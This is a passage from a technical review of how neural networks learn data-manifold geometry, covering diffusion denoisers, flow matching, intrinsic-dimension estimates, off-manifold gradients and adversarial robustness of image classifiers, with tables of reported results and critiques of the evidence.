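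Curvature enters through the inner product of x − Π(x) and Π(x) − x₀. On a flat subspace, these vectors are perpendicular, so their inner product is zero. On a circle, the arc bends away from a noisy point outside it, so clean points farther along the arc contribute less than they would on a straight line. For a noisy point inside the circle, they contribute more.

The effect on the slopes is small at low noise. For data spread evenly on a circle of radius 1 with h = 0.01, the ideal denoiser's radial derivative on the circle is about 0.005 instead of zero, and the score's is about −99.5 instead of −100. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) bounds the ideal denoiser's derivative on general curved manifolds. At low noise, the bound in normal directions is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the reach, while the derivative in tangent directions stays of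 order one.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network can approximate the score to within an error ε using roughly ε^(−k/β) nonzero weights, where β measures smoothness. The network's size grows only polynomially with the ambient dimension. Their learning guarantees apply to the network with the lowest training loss in a specified class, and do not establish that gradient descent finds this network.

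### Counting normal directions with a trained network

In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) used the score's large component normal to the manifold to measure the manifold's intrinsic dimension. They proved that, for a fixed point x near a smooth compact manifold, the direction of the score approaches the direction from x to the nearest point on the manifold as the noise goes to zero. They prove this by writing the score as a weighted average of the vectors from x to all points on the manifold, with weights that concentrate around the nearest point as the noise shrinks.

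The test has four steps:

1. Choose a data point and make 4d copies of it with a small amount of noise.
2. Compute the trained network's score at every copy and put the vectors into a matrix.
3. Calculate the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of d perpendicular directions.
4. Find the largest drop in the sorted singular values. The number of values after the drop is the estimated intrinsic dimension.

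The drop occurs because the noise moves the copies in every normal direction, and the score points against each of these movements. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the score's component in a normal direction is typically about 100 in magnitude. Its component in a tangent direction stays of order 1 if the data density varies smoothly over distances of order 1.

For data in 100 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. For 32 by 32 pixel images, which have 1,024 dimensions, they used a convolutional diffusion model. One family of images has squares of varying brightness and the other has soft blobs of varying width, all at fixed positions. The table compares their results with those of a standard estimator based on distances to the 20 nearest neighbors.

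| Data | True dimension | Estimate from the score | Estimate from neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 9.5 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 34.0 |
| Curve that spans all 100 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Squares | 10 | 11 | 8.2 |
| Squares | 20 | 22 | 14.4 |
| Squares | 100 | 100 | 34.4 |
| Blobs | 10 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Blobs | 20 | 21 | 15.8 |
| Blobs | 100 | 98 | 35.3 |

The score-based estimates were all within two dimensions of the true values. The spheres alone are weak evidence that the networks learned curved geometry, because a k-dimensional sphere spans a flat subspace of dimension k + 1, and both sphere estimates match that number. The curve and the blobs are stronger evidence, because a method that fits a single flat subspace estimated 98 dimensions for the curve and 985 for the 100 blobs.

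Each estimate in the table is the largest across many data points. Stanczuk and colleagues argued that errors usually make the estimate too low. When they concentrated the data increasingly on part of a 10-dimensional sphere, the maximum stayed at 10 for two moderate settings but fell to 7 for the most extreme one. The method tolerated errors in the score better than it tolerated extreme concentration of the data. On a 25-dimensional sphere, the drop stayed in the correct place after they added random errors almost half as long as the score.

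Estimates at individual points are less reliable. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) tested how well several methods rank points by local dimension in mixtures of manifolds with different dimensions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, two versions of the singular-value test scored between 0.34 and 0.75 on four mixtures. A newer diffusion-based method, FLIPD, scored 1 on all four. Stanczuk and colleagues had distinguished a 10-dimensional sphere from a 30-dimensional one, with estimates of 10 and 31, but the test did less well on these mixtures.

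### Learning the projection first

These results show that trained diffusion models contain information about the normal space, but not how the models learn it. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-stage training procedure called collapse and refine. At low noise, the normal part of the score grows like 1/h, while the part describing density and curvature stays bounded. The first stage therefore learns the projection onto the manifold, and the second learns the rest of the score.

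The first-stage network has two layers that share their weights, which makes its output the gradient of a single function, as the true score is. Huang and colleagues proved that training brings the network's denoised points to within an average distance of order h of the true projections. The proof assumes the following:

- The network is infinitely wide and uses a smooth activation function, the error function.
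- Training uses the exact data distribution instead of a finite sample.
- The output coefficients stay fixed, while the other weights follow a gradient flow with added noise and weight decay.
- The added noise and the weight decay fade very slowly.

After training time s, the prescribed strength of the added noise is (1 + log(1 + s)/Γ)^(−1/3), where Γ must exceed an unspecified threshold. The strength falls to half its initial value after a training time of about e^(7Γ), or about 10¹⁵ for Γ = 5. The theorem therefore establishes the limit of training but doesn't give a practical training time.

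In the second stage, the projection stays fixed and a network with random hidden features learns the remaining part of the score. Only the network's output weights change, so the problem has no bad local minima. The exponents in the resulting error bound depend on the intrinsic dimension k. The network receives only the projected point, so it can't represent corrections that depend on the distance from the manifold, and the bound includes an extra term for this error.

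Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a mixture of Gaussians in a 5-dimensional subspace of 100-dimensional space, with h = 0.01. They trained a ReLU network of width 200 for 1,000 steps per stage. The learned normal slope was −98.3, within 1.7% of the predicted −100, and the network identified five tangent directions without being given their number.

The architecture accounts for much of this result. The network's formula includes the term −x/h, which has a slope of −100 in every direction, and a learned matrix WWᵀ/h that cancels it in the tangent directions. An added penalty pushes WWᵀ towards being a projector. Training therefore had to find the five directions to keep and remove the matrix's response to the other 95. The measured slope corresponds to a leftover response of about 0.017 in the tested direction. The experiment shows that the subspace can be learned from noisy data, but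 learning it would be harder without these built-in terms.

### Flow matching: normal displacements shrink

Flow matching is a related way to generate data. A network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to data between time 0 and time 1. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which an optimal transport plan pairs noise points with data points to minimize the average squared distance between them. Each pair defines a straight path.

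At time t, the velocity is (Q(x) − x)/(1 − t), where Q(x) is the predicted endpoint and acts as a denoiser. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that Q has zero derivative in directions normal to the manifold at the endpoint. A small normal displacement n therefore changes at the rate −n/(1 − t), so a displacement introduced at time t₀ has (1 − t)/(1 − t₀) times its original length at time t. Between times 0.5 and 0.99, it shrinks to 2% of its original length. A tangent displacement approaches a nonzero limit and moves the generated point along the manifold.

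The velocity field itself is very sensitive near the end. At t = 0.99 its normal derivative is −100, the same as the score's at h = 0.01. Because the derivative is negative, the velocity removes the displacement instead of amplifying it.

The theorem covers the ideal velocity field and very small displacements. It assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold, that the pairing is optimal for the complete distributions, and that the function defining the pairing meets certain smoothness conditions. In practice, noise and data are paired within small batches. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that the paths generated by sparse ReLU networks approach the ideal ones as the batches become larger and more numerous, if the optimization error also vanishes. One term in their bound shrinks only as the batch size to the power −1/k, so halving that term when k = 10 requires batches 1,024 times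 as large. The result also holds only up to a time before 1.

The paths can agree even when their derivatives differ, and the derivatives determine how displacements shrink. Fukumizu and colleagues therefore checked the derivatives in experiments. On data from a circle, the eigenvalues of the trained field's rescaled Jacobian came close to the predicted values of 0 for the tangent direction and −1 for the normal direction. Larger batches made the convergence smoother.

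They then trained a network on handwritten digits from MNIST, whose intrinsic dimension is unknown. At t = 0.98, about 100 of the 784 eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, as expected if the images have roughly 100 tangent directions. The singular-value test of Stanczuk and colleagues gave estimates from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods measure directions that a generator preserves, so they may share errors. For CIFAR-10 photographs, random changes to the starting noise left the generated image almost the same, while changes in the most sensitive directions altered it slightly.

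### Predicting the distance to each class

A classifier can also learn from points moved off the manifold. *Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) trains a network to output the distance from the input to each class manifold. The predicted class is the one with the smallest distance, and the network can reject an input that is too far from every class.

Each off-manifold training example is a data point moved a small amount in a tangent direction and then a chosen amount δ in a normal direction. If both steps are short compared with the manifold's radius of curvature, the example's distance to the manifold is close to δ. The target is δ for the point's own class and a fixed large value, such as 1, for the other class. The original data points have a target of zero for their own class.

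Chetan and Kwatra tested the method on separated spheres, two intertwined Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), and a version of Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres with fewer intrinsic dimensions than the original. The table gives the root mean squared test error.

| Data | Intrinsic dimension | Ambient dimension | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated spheres | 1 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Separated spheres | 1 | 500 | 0.0006 |
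| Swiss rolls | 1 | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Swiss rolls | 1 | 500 | 0.0043 |
| Concentric spheres | 25 | 500 | 0.0016 |
| Concentric spheres | 50 | 500 | 0.0037 |

These errors apply only to points on the manifolds and in the thin bands where the displaced training points lie. For the 50-dimensional concentric spheres, the bands were 0.14 wide, almost half the 0.3 gap between the spheres. Training used 500,000 points on the manifolds and 6 million displaced ones.

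The standard classifier had the same layers as Distance Learner but learned only class labels from clean data. Both networks classified every clean test point correctly. Under PGD attacks on the Swiss rolls and concentric spheres with 50 intrinsic dimensions, Distance Learner was far more robust than the standard classifier and about as robust as classifiers trained on adversarial examples. It also outperformed the standard classifier on 25-dimensional concentric spheres.

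Classifying by true distances would explain this robustness. On the 50-dimensional concentric spheres, 449 of the 450 normal directions are empty. A step in any of these directions adds the same amount to the squared distance to each class, so the prediction does not change, as with the nearest-neighbor classifier on PLANES.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the distance target from that of the displaced points. Training a classifier on the same displaced points with ordinary class labels would help separate them. The attacks may also have missed some of the network's weaknesses. Each output passes through a sigmoid function, which is nearly flat when its output is close to the target values 0 and 1, and very small gradients can keep PGD from finding adversarial examples that exist.

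### Between and beyond the displaced points

Gaussian noise has a positive density everywhere, so in principle the denoising loss determines the ideal output at every point in the space. But a finite training run constrains the network only where displaced points occur. In high dimensions, even the region immediately around the data may contain none of these points.

With h = 0.01 and 95 normal directions, a noisy point is typically 0.97 from the subspace, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Fewer than one in a trillion noisy points are within 0.5 of it. A clean data point, or one displaced by 0.1 in a single normal direction, is therefore an unusual input for a denoiser trained at this noise level. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the built-in linear terms gave the denoiser the correct slope in this region, but a general network has to extrapolate.

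Most diffusion models train at many noise levels, so their training points lie at many distances from the manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues used standard deviations from 0.01 to 4 for their 100-dimensional data. But the network also receives the noise level as an input, so it can respond differently to the same point at different levels. Their singular-value test avoids this problem because it evaluates the network at points whose noise matches the level it is given.

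Distance Learner covers distances evenly up to the edge of the band, but covers directions poorly. The paper describes each normal step as a combination of perpendicular unit vectors with random coefficients between 0 and 1. Since the coefficients are never negative, about 75% of a typical step's squared length lies along the direction of the vectors' sum, and no step from the same data point goes the opposite way. The vectors can differ from point to point, which may widen the coverage, but giving the coefficients random signs would avoid the problem.

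The training data has no examples of how the distance should grow outside the bands. Chetan and Kwatra found that the predicted distances still increased smoothly there, and that the network correctly rejected points far from the Swiss rolls, while the standard classifier assigned them to a class with nearly full confidence. They examined two-dimensional slices, which leave most directions in a 500-dimensional space untested. The outputs are also not true distances everywhere, because the target for the other class is fixed. For example, a point on the outer sphere is 0.3 from the inner one, but the network learns to output 1 for that distance.

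The displaced points also have to be positioned accurately. For the robustness tests on Swiss rolls, Chetan and Kwatra calculated the normal directions from the known formula because directions estimated from neighboring data points were not accurate enough.

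## How far the results carry over to natural data

Tests on natural data have to approximate the low-dimensional structure that is known exactly in synthetic data. The tests closest to the synthetic settings project real images onto a flat subspace. Others estimate a curved surface with an autoencoder, or compare dimensions and distances without using tangent spaces.

### Digits forced onto a flat subspace

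Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which a dataset varies most. Keeping only the first k components moves every image onto a flat k-dimensional surface with a known projector. Melamed and colleagues did this to the handwritten digits of MNIST in 2023, with k = 32, to test smaller starting weights. The smaller weights helped against attacks normal to the subspace but hardly against attacks within it.

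The frozen-weight mechanism therefore works with real digits and real labels. But the projection removed all variation along the 752 discarded directions. The original digits need 86 components to capture 90% of their variance and 153 to capture 95%, so keeping only 32 components discards more than 10% of the variance. The original digits don't vary at all along a few directions, such as those of the corner pixels, which are always black, but they vary a little along most of the others.

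Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, also projected MNIST onto its principal components, but changed the gradient directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 neurons and added a multiple of ‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖ to the loss. This ratio, the inverse square root of the tangent share, is 1 for a fully tangent gradient and 5.3 for a random direction when k = 28 and d = 784. They reported that the penalty made networks more robust.

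The penalty constrains only the ratio, so training can lower it without reducing the off-manifold sensitivity. If the tangent and normal parts of the gradient both have length 1, the ratio is 1.41. Tripling only the tangent part lowers the ratio to 1.05. The subspace is also uncertain, because the paper describes 28 both as the rank of the projection and as the number of components for each class. With 28 components for each of ten classes, the subspace could have up to 280 dimensions, and a random direction would have a tangent share of up to 36%.

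Projection also makes the task harder. The baseline network reached 92% accuracy on the projected digits, while much smaller networks in the same paper exceeded 97% on the original ones. Some of the discarded directions must therefore have carried information about the label.

### Tangent shares on learned manifolds

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues used a decoder with 10 latent factors to generate 32 by 32 pixel images of digits, then measured what fraction of each input gradient's length was tangent to the curved manifold of these images. Squaring their average fractions gives the approximate share of the gradient's squared length that is tangent to the manifold.

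| Vector | Length fraction | Approximate tangent share |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient after standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Input × Gradient after standard training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

The average tangent direction carries about 11 times as much of the squared gradient as the average normal direction after standard training, and about 87 times as much after adversarial training. More than half of the adversarially trained network's squared gradient is still in normal directions, because there are 1,014 of them. The standard network classified over 99% of test images correctly, so a network can be highly accurate even when most of its squared gradient is in normal directions.

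During training, the tangent share began at the random baseline, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. It did not fall under adversarial training. Training on random labels also produced some alignment, so the network learned part of the data's geometry without informative labels. A possible reason comes from the case of flat data, where gradient descent adds multiples of the inputs to the weights whatever the labels are.

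Input × Gradient is an explanation method that multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its pixel. Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with new random seeds for the autoencoder, the dataset and the classifier, and this method always had the largest tangent share of the four they compared. The images may explain this result more than the networks do, because the product is zero at black pixels and changing the latent factors hardly affects the black background. Multiplying by the image can therefore raise the tangent share whatever the network has learned.

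Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, to change only the ambient dimension. Because interpolation is linear, the enlarged images lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 of the 65,536 dimensions. The length fractions fell for every method, but the random baseline also fell, from 0.1 to 0.012. A lower fraction alone therefore does not establish that the network became worse at ignoring normal directions.

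A small set of latent factors did not give realistic images for CIFAR-10, so Bordt and colleagues passed its photographs through an autoencoder with 144 latent factors and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. In the examples they showed to participants in a user study, the gradient had an average length fraction of 0.27, or a tangent share of about 7%. This is only slightly above the random baseline of 4.7%, while the gradient's tangent share on the small digits was about ten times the random baseline.

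The learned manifold can bias the two measurements in different ways. The digits have exact tangent spaces, but they are smoother than real handwriting and vary in only as many ways as the researchers allowed. For the photographs, the result depends on whether 144 is the right number of dimensions. If the images vary in fewer ways, the estimated tangent space includes directions in which the data hardly vary, which raises both the measured share and the baseline. If they vary in more ways, the autoencoder removes some of the variation before the images reach the classifier.

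### Robustness and readable gradients

The input gradients of robust image classifiers often show recognizable parts of the object, while those of standard classifiers look like noise. In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues attributed this difference to off-manifold robustness, which makes the gradient mostly tangent to the data manifold. Moving along tangent directions changes an image in realistic ways.

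In the experiments, networks trained with adversarial examples, with random noise, and with a penalty on the size of the gradient all showed off-manifold robustness, although none of these methods distinguishes tangent from normal directions. The distinction comes from the classification loss, which rises if the slopes that separate the training images shrink, but not if slopes shrink in normal directions, where the images do not vary. The same thing happens with weight decay when the data lie on a flat subspace.

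Srinivas and colleagues measured the readability of a network's gradients by their similarity to the score computed by a diffusion model, and found greater similarity in networks with more off-manifold robustness. They distinguished weak robustness, a middle range that matches the best possible classifier, and excessive robustness. These ranges differ in accuracy as well as readability, so a stronger penalty does not always improve the network.

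The learned models could produce part of this correlation. An autoencoder's tangent directions and a diffusion model's score both tend to be smooth patterns, so a classifier's gradient would align better with both if it became smoother for any reason, even if the classifier had learned nothing specific about the data manifold. Comparing the gradients with random patterns of equal smoothness would separate the effect of smoothness from that of learning about the manifold.

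Srinivas and colleagues also proved that the best possible classifier has a gradient tangent to the part of the data manifold that carries the signal. The proof assumes that the gradients of the class densities are tangent, which depends on how the classes are arranged. Suppose two classes lie on the same flat subspace, with Gaussian noise of variance h added so that their densities are defined everywhere. At a normal displacement n, both log densities have the normal gradient −n/h. The best classifier depends on the difference between the log densities, so the normal parts cancel.

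If the classes lie instead on parallel planes at heights a and −a, the two normal gradients are −(n − a)/h and −(n + a)/h. They differ by 2a/h, so the best classifier has a steep slope in the normal direction. The explanation therefore applies to natural images to the extent that the classes share one manifold. If cats and dogs lie on separate surfaces, like the clusters in the dimension-gap theorem, part of a good classifier's gradient should be normal to both.

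### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that a standard decision boundary runs very close to the data manifold and almost parallel to it. The boundary passes just below the manifold where the training images show cats and just above it where they show guacamole. An adversary can then change an image's predicted class with a short step perpendicular to the manifold.

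In this model, training first moves the decision boundary close to the manifold, a phase Shamir and colleagues call clinging. It then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. A steep slope in the normal direction makes this easier, because a shallow dimple is then enough to produce a confident prediction.

The dimpled model offers a simple explanation for a puzzling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They adversarially altered every training image toward a wrong class, labeled it as that class, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the model, the attack moves a cat from ε above the boundary to ε below it, and moves guacamole the opposite way. A boundary that fits the altered images and their new labels again lies ε below the original cats and ε above the original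 guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data from a line in a plane and from a plane in three-dimensional space, where they could watch both phases directly. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the clinging phase, although we can't tell from distance alone whether the boundary is parallel to the data manifold.

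One study used autoencoders to estimate tangent spaces for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then ran PGD attacks that were unrestricted, restricted to normal directions, or restricted to tangent directions. The normal attacks needed only slightly longer perturbations than the unrestricted ones, while the tangent attacks needed much longer ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tangent perturbations also looked meaningful. For example, one recolored an airplane and shortened its wings, making it resemble a bird.

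The main weakness of this evidence is that a randomly oriented subspace would give the same order of distances. If the classifier is roughly linear near the image and its gradient has tangent share s, the shortest tangent perturbation is 1/√s times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. For a normal perturbation, the factor is 1/√(1 − s). A gradient unrelated to the manifold has s = k/d on average:

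| k/d | Tangent distance, relative to unrestricted | Normal distance, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 1.05 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1.01 |

Shamir and colleagues note that a typical autoencoder's latent space is one to two orders of magnitude smaller than its input space, which corresponds to these two rows. The distances support the dimpled model only if the tangent distance is larger than the random value, which their order alone does not establish. Shamir and colleagues also acknowledge that the autoencoder may overestimate the intrinsic dimension. This would give the tangent attack extra directions and shorten its perturbations, so the bias works against their finding.

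How the perturbations look is also weak evidence. Bordt and colleagues observed that even a random vector looks structured after it is projected onto the tangent space of their decoder. So a projected perturbation may resemble part of a bird partly because the autoencoder can produce only structured changes.

The measurements by Bordt and colleagues also cast doubt on the clinging phase. As a boundary becomes parallel to the manifold, its gradient should become more nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but on their digits the tangent share rose early in training. By the linear estimate above, a tangent share of 10% makes the tangent distance 3.2 times the unrestricted one, compared with 10 times for a randomly oriented gradient. The later fall in the tangent share matches the dimpled model better, because it happened as the labels were being fitted.

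When data lie on a flat subspace through the origin, a steep normal slope can come from initial weights that training leaves unchanged, so it need not arise because it helps training. On curved manifolds or separate clusters, training can create a normal slope, so on natural images a steep slope could still arise because it helps training.

Experiments by Bell and colleagues raise a further difficulty for the dimpled model. They measured an image's persistence, the largest amount of Gaussian noise at which it keeps its predicted class in at least 70% of random trials. For VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.0146 for ordinary images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. In the dimpled model, large regions of the wrong class lie just above and below the manifold, so an adversarial image should be about as stable as an ordinary one at the same distance from the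 boundary. Adversarial images may lie closer to the boundary, which would explain some of the 13-fold difference. But persistence also dropped abruptly where a path from an image to its adversarial version crossed the boundary, which suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial region.

### Why the sphere bound does not explain MNIST

On concentric spheres, the error rate alone limits how far errors can be from typical data points, and trained networks came close to that limit. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a similar limit could explain adversarial examples on MNIST. Such a limit has to hold for every possible set of errors, so one set with a low error rate that is far from typical data points is enough to rule out a tight limit.

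They built such a set from a half-space, which contains every image beyond a threshold along one direction. They used the direction in which the digits vary most and set the threshold so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. The table compares this set with the errors of two trained networks and with a half-space along a low-variance direction.

| Set of errors | Error rate | Average distance to the nearest error |
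|---|---|---|
| Half-space, high-variance direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Standard convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Half-space, low-variance direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The standard network's errors are about five times closer to the digits than a 1% error rate would require. The adversarially trained network has twice the error rate, but its errors are almost four times as far away. On the spheres, by contrast, networks that have reached the limit can increase this distance only by making fewer errors. As on the spheres, the attacks may have missed the nearest errors, particularly for the adversarially trained network.

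The difference comes from how the variance is distributed. Data on a sphere varies equally in every direction, so all half-spaces with the same error rate are equally far from it. In MNIST, about 100 directions contain most of the variance. If the digits were Gaussian along the two directions in the table, the thresholds would imply standard deviations of about 2.8 and 0.023. A boundary across the second direction misclassifies almost no digits but passes within 0.084 of a typical one.

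MNIST therefore resembles the tilted linear classifier more than the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues thought a version of their theorem might hold for data with large variance in enough directions, but MNIST has too few such directions for the theorem to explain its adversarial examples.

### Directions that are almost empty

Fine texture, camera noise and image compression give natural images a small variance in almost every direction. For CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues needed 98 of the 3,072 principal components to capture 90% of the variance and 216 to capture 95%. The other 2,856 components account for the last 5%, so their average variance is about 1/250 that of the first 216.

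In a linear model, training speed is proportional to variance, so gradient descent needs about 250 times as many steps in such a direction. The weights there still change, but a normal training run may leave them far from the values they would eventually reach. Those values can reflect both chance correlations in the training set and fine detail that helps to identify the object. An almost empty direction can therefore combine some leftover slope, as on flat subspaces, with some learned slope, as on shifted clusters, and the input gradient does not separate the two.

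Training on flat data generally still adjusts every weight in a small convolutional filter, so the exact explanation for large normal gradients on flat data does not transfer to convolutional networks for photographs. Bell and colleagues' tests on projected digits did not resolve the matter, because they used fully connected networks. Convolutional networks can nevertheless be just as sensitive in normal directions.

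Noise also blurs the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold images. If every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the image is typically about 0.55 away from the clean surface. A common benchmark lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, which gives a maximum length of 1.74, so this noise moves the image almost a third as far as the attack can.

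The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 along any single direction, so an adversarial step of 0.55 along one fixed normal direction is 55 standard deviations from the clean surface. To distinguish this step from ordinary noise, one needs to know how much the data vary in the direction of the step, because the distance from an estimated manifold does not separate the two.

### How many dimensions natural images have

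The tangent share depends on the intrinsic dimension k, and different methods for estimating k give widely different values for the same photographs. The figures below are all for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Dimension | Random tangent share |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, within each class | about 10 | 0.3% |
| Two nearest neighbors, within each class | 20 to 24 | 0.7% |
| Principal components for 90% of the variance | 98 | 3.2% |
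| Latent factors chosen by Bordt and colleagues | 144 | 4.7% |
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 216 | 7.0% |

The methods measure different things. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. It counts the directions that dominate the variance and nearly ignores the rest. Data with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in 3,000 others have a participation ratio of 17, although they vary in 3,010 directions. Conversely, a circle has a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

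The two-nearest-neighbors method estimates dimension by comparing each point's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbors. On a k-dimensional surface, half of the points have a second neighbor less than 2^(1/k) times as far away as the first. That factor is 2 for a curve (k = 1) but only 1.035 for k = 20. The method underestimates k unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k. With very dense samples it overestimates k, because the nearest neighbors differ mainly by noise, which spreads in every direction.

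The number of dimensions in natural images depends on the scale of the changes being measured, so there is no single correct estimate. Large changes such as lighting and pose may involve a few dozen dimensions, while fine texture adds many more. On a synthetic dataset, the researcher sets the number of dimensions, k, in advance, so a tangent share of 5% has a clear meaning. On CIFAR-10, changing the estimate of k changes both the random baseline and the part of the gradient that counts as tangent.

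### The inputs that a classifier accepts

In March 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reported a link between the robustness of 18 CIFAR-10 networks and the dimension of the set of inputs each network accepts as a given class. This result does not depend on estimated tangent spaces. For each class, the paper collects inputs that a network accepts with more than 90% confidence. Each search starts from random pixel values and changes them to raise the confidence until it passes 90%.

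For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, the accepted inputs had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs in a class. One moderately robust CIFAR-10 network still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. Recognizable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for the most robust networks, in classes where the ratio was unusually low.

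Standard networks therefore make confident predictions on a vast range of inputs that look like noise. The hidden manifold model is a simpler case, in which two networks that agree on the data can give unrelated answers on random inputs. The reported dimensions describe how the collected samples spread out. A low value does not mean that the set of inputs classified with more than 90% confidence is a thin surface. If a continuous network is more than 90% confident at some point, it is also more than 90% confident at every point close enough to it, so the set can extend a short way in all 3,072 directions, however robust the network is.

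The search procedure also affects the measured dimensions. Random pixel values have a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, the accepted inputs are still almost entirely starting noise, so the set of them has a high dimension too. The paper also found that random points lie closer to higher-dimensional accepted sets. Part of this correlation follows from the procedure, because short searches preserve more of the starting noise. Searches that started from natural images gave similar distances, which supports the distance measurements but does not test the dimension measurements.

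The tilted linear classifier is a counterexample to the paper's suggestion that a network can become robust only if its accepted sets have a low dimension. With a = 0 it is as robust as possible, yet it accepts every point on one side of the boundary, whatever the point's normal coordinates. In 3,072 dimensions, such a set has a participation ratio close to 3,072. Ignoring a normal direction is different from rejecting points that have moved far along it, and only rejecting them makes the accepted set smaller. The correlation across the 18 networks may therefore reflect how current robust training methods affect photograph classifiers rather than a requirement for robustness.

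### From known circles to language models

The manifold hypothesis also applies to a language model's activations, where the true surface is unknown. Mackey and colleagues estimated tangent spaces there in November 2026, after testing their method on the small network with known geometry. That network has 16-dimensional activations, adds numbers modulo 53, and reconstructs a list of eight numbers.

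The addition task uses two circles, which together occupy four dimensions, and the reconstruction task uses eight other dimensions. This allows a direct test of the estimated tangent spaces. The vector from the origin to a point is perpendicular to the tangent if the point is on a circle centered at the origin, and parallel to the tangent if the point is on a straight ray from the origin. Keeping only the tangent part of an activation should therefore preserve the reconstruction and destroy the addition.

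The network behaved as expected. With only the tangent part of the activations, it reconstructed the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the addition task fell to chance. With only the normal part, it added correctly, but its reconstructions became much worse. This is stronger evidence than a small angle between estimated and true tangent spaces, because the split changed what the network could do. Mackey and colleagues cautioned that the test favors the method, because the circles are nearly perfect and 16 dimensions are enough for the two tasks to use separate directions.

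They then applied the method to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. At each activation, they split the Jacobian from the activation's layer to the final layer into a tangent part and a normal part, and averaged each part over many activations. They tested how well the two averages identified concepts a model was using, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. The normal average performed better overall, although they had expected the tangent average to contain most of the information.

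Before averaging, the sizes of the two parts were roughly proportional to their numbers of dimensions, much as they would be for a randomly oriented Jacobian. Averaging then shrank the tangent part more, particularly in the middle and late layers, because contributions from different activations canceled. For example, if the output at angle θ on a unit circle is cos 2θ, the tangent gradient reaches a length of 2 at some points but averages to zero over the circle. The tangent average can therefore be small even when the model responds strongly to movement along the manifold.

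The informative normal part is harder to reconcile with the two-layer network on flat data, whose normal gradient is random and so could not help identify concepts. Training must therefore have shaped the language models' response in many of the directions that the method counts as normal.

Some of those directions may really be tangent. Mackey and colleagues carried the differences between neighboring tokens (the units of text the model reads) forward to each layer and kept only the directions that contributed most. This method counts any true tangent direction below the cutoff as normal, along with the information in that direction. The small network could not show how often this happens in a large model, which has to represent far more features than it has dimensions.
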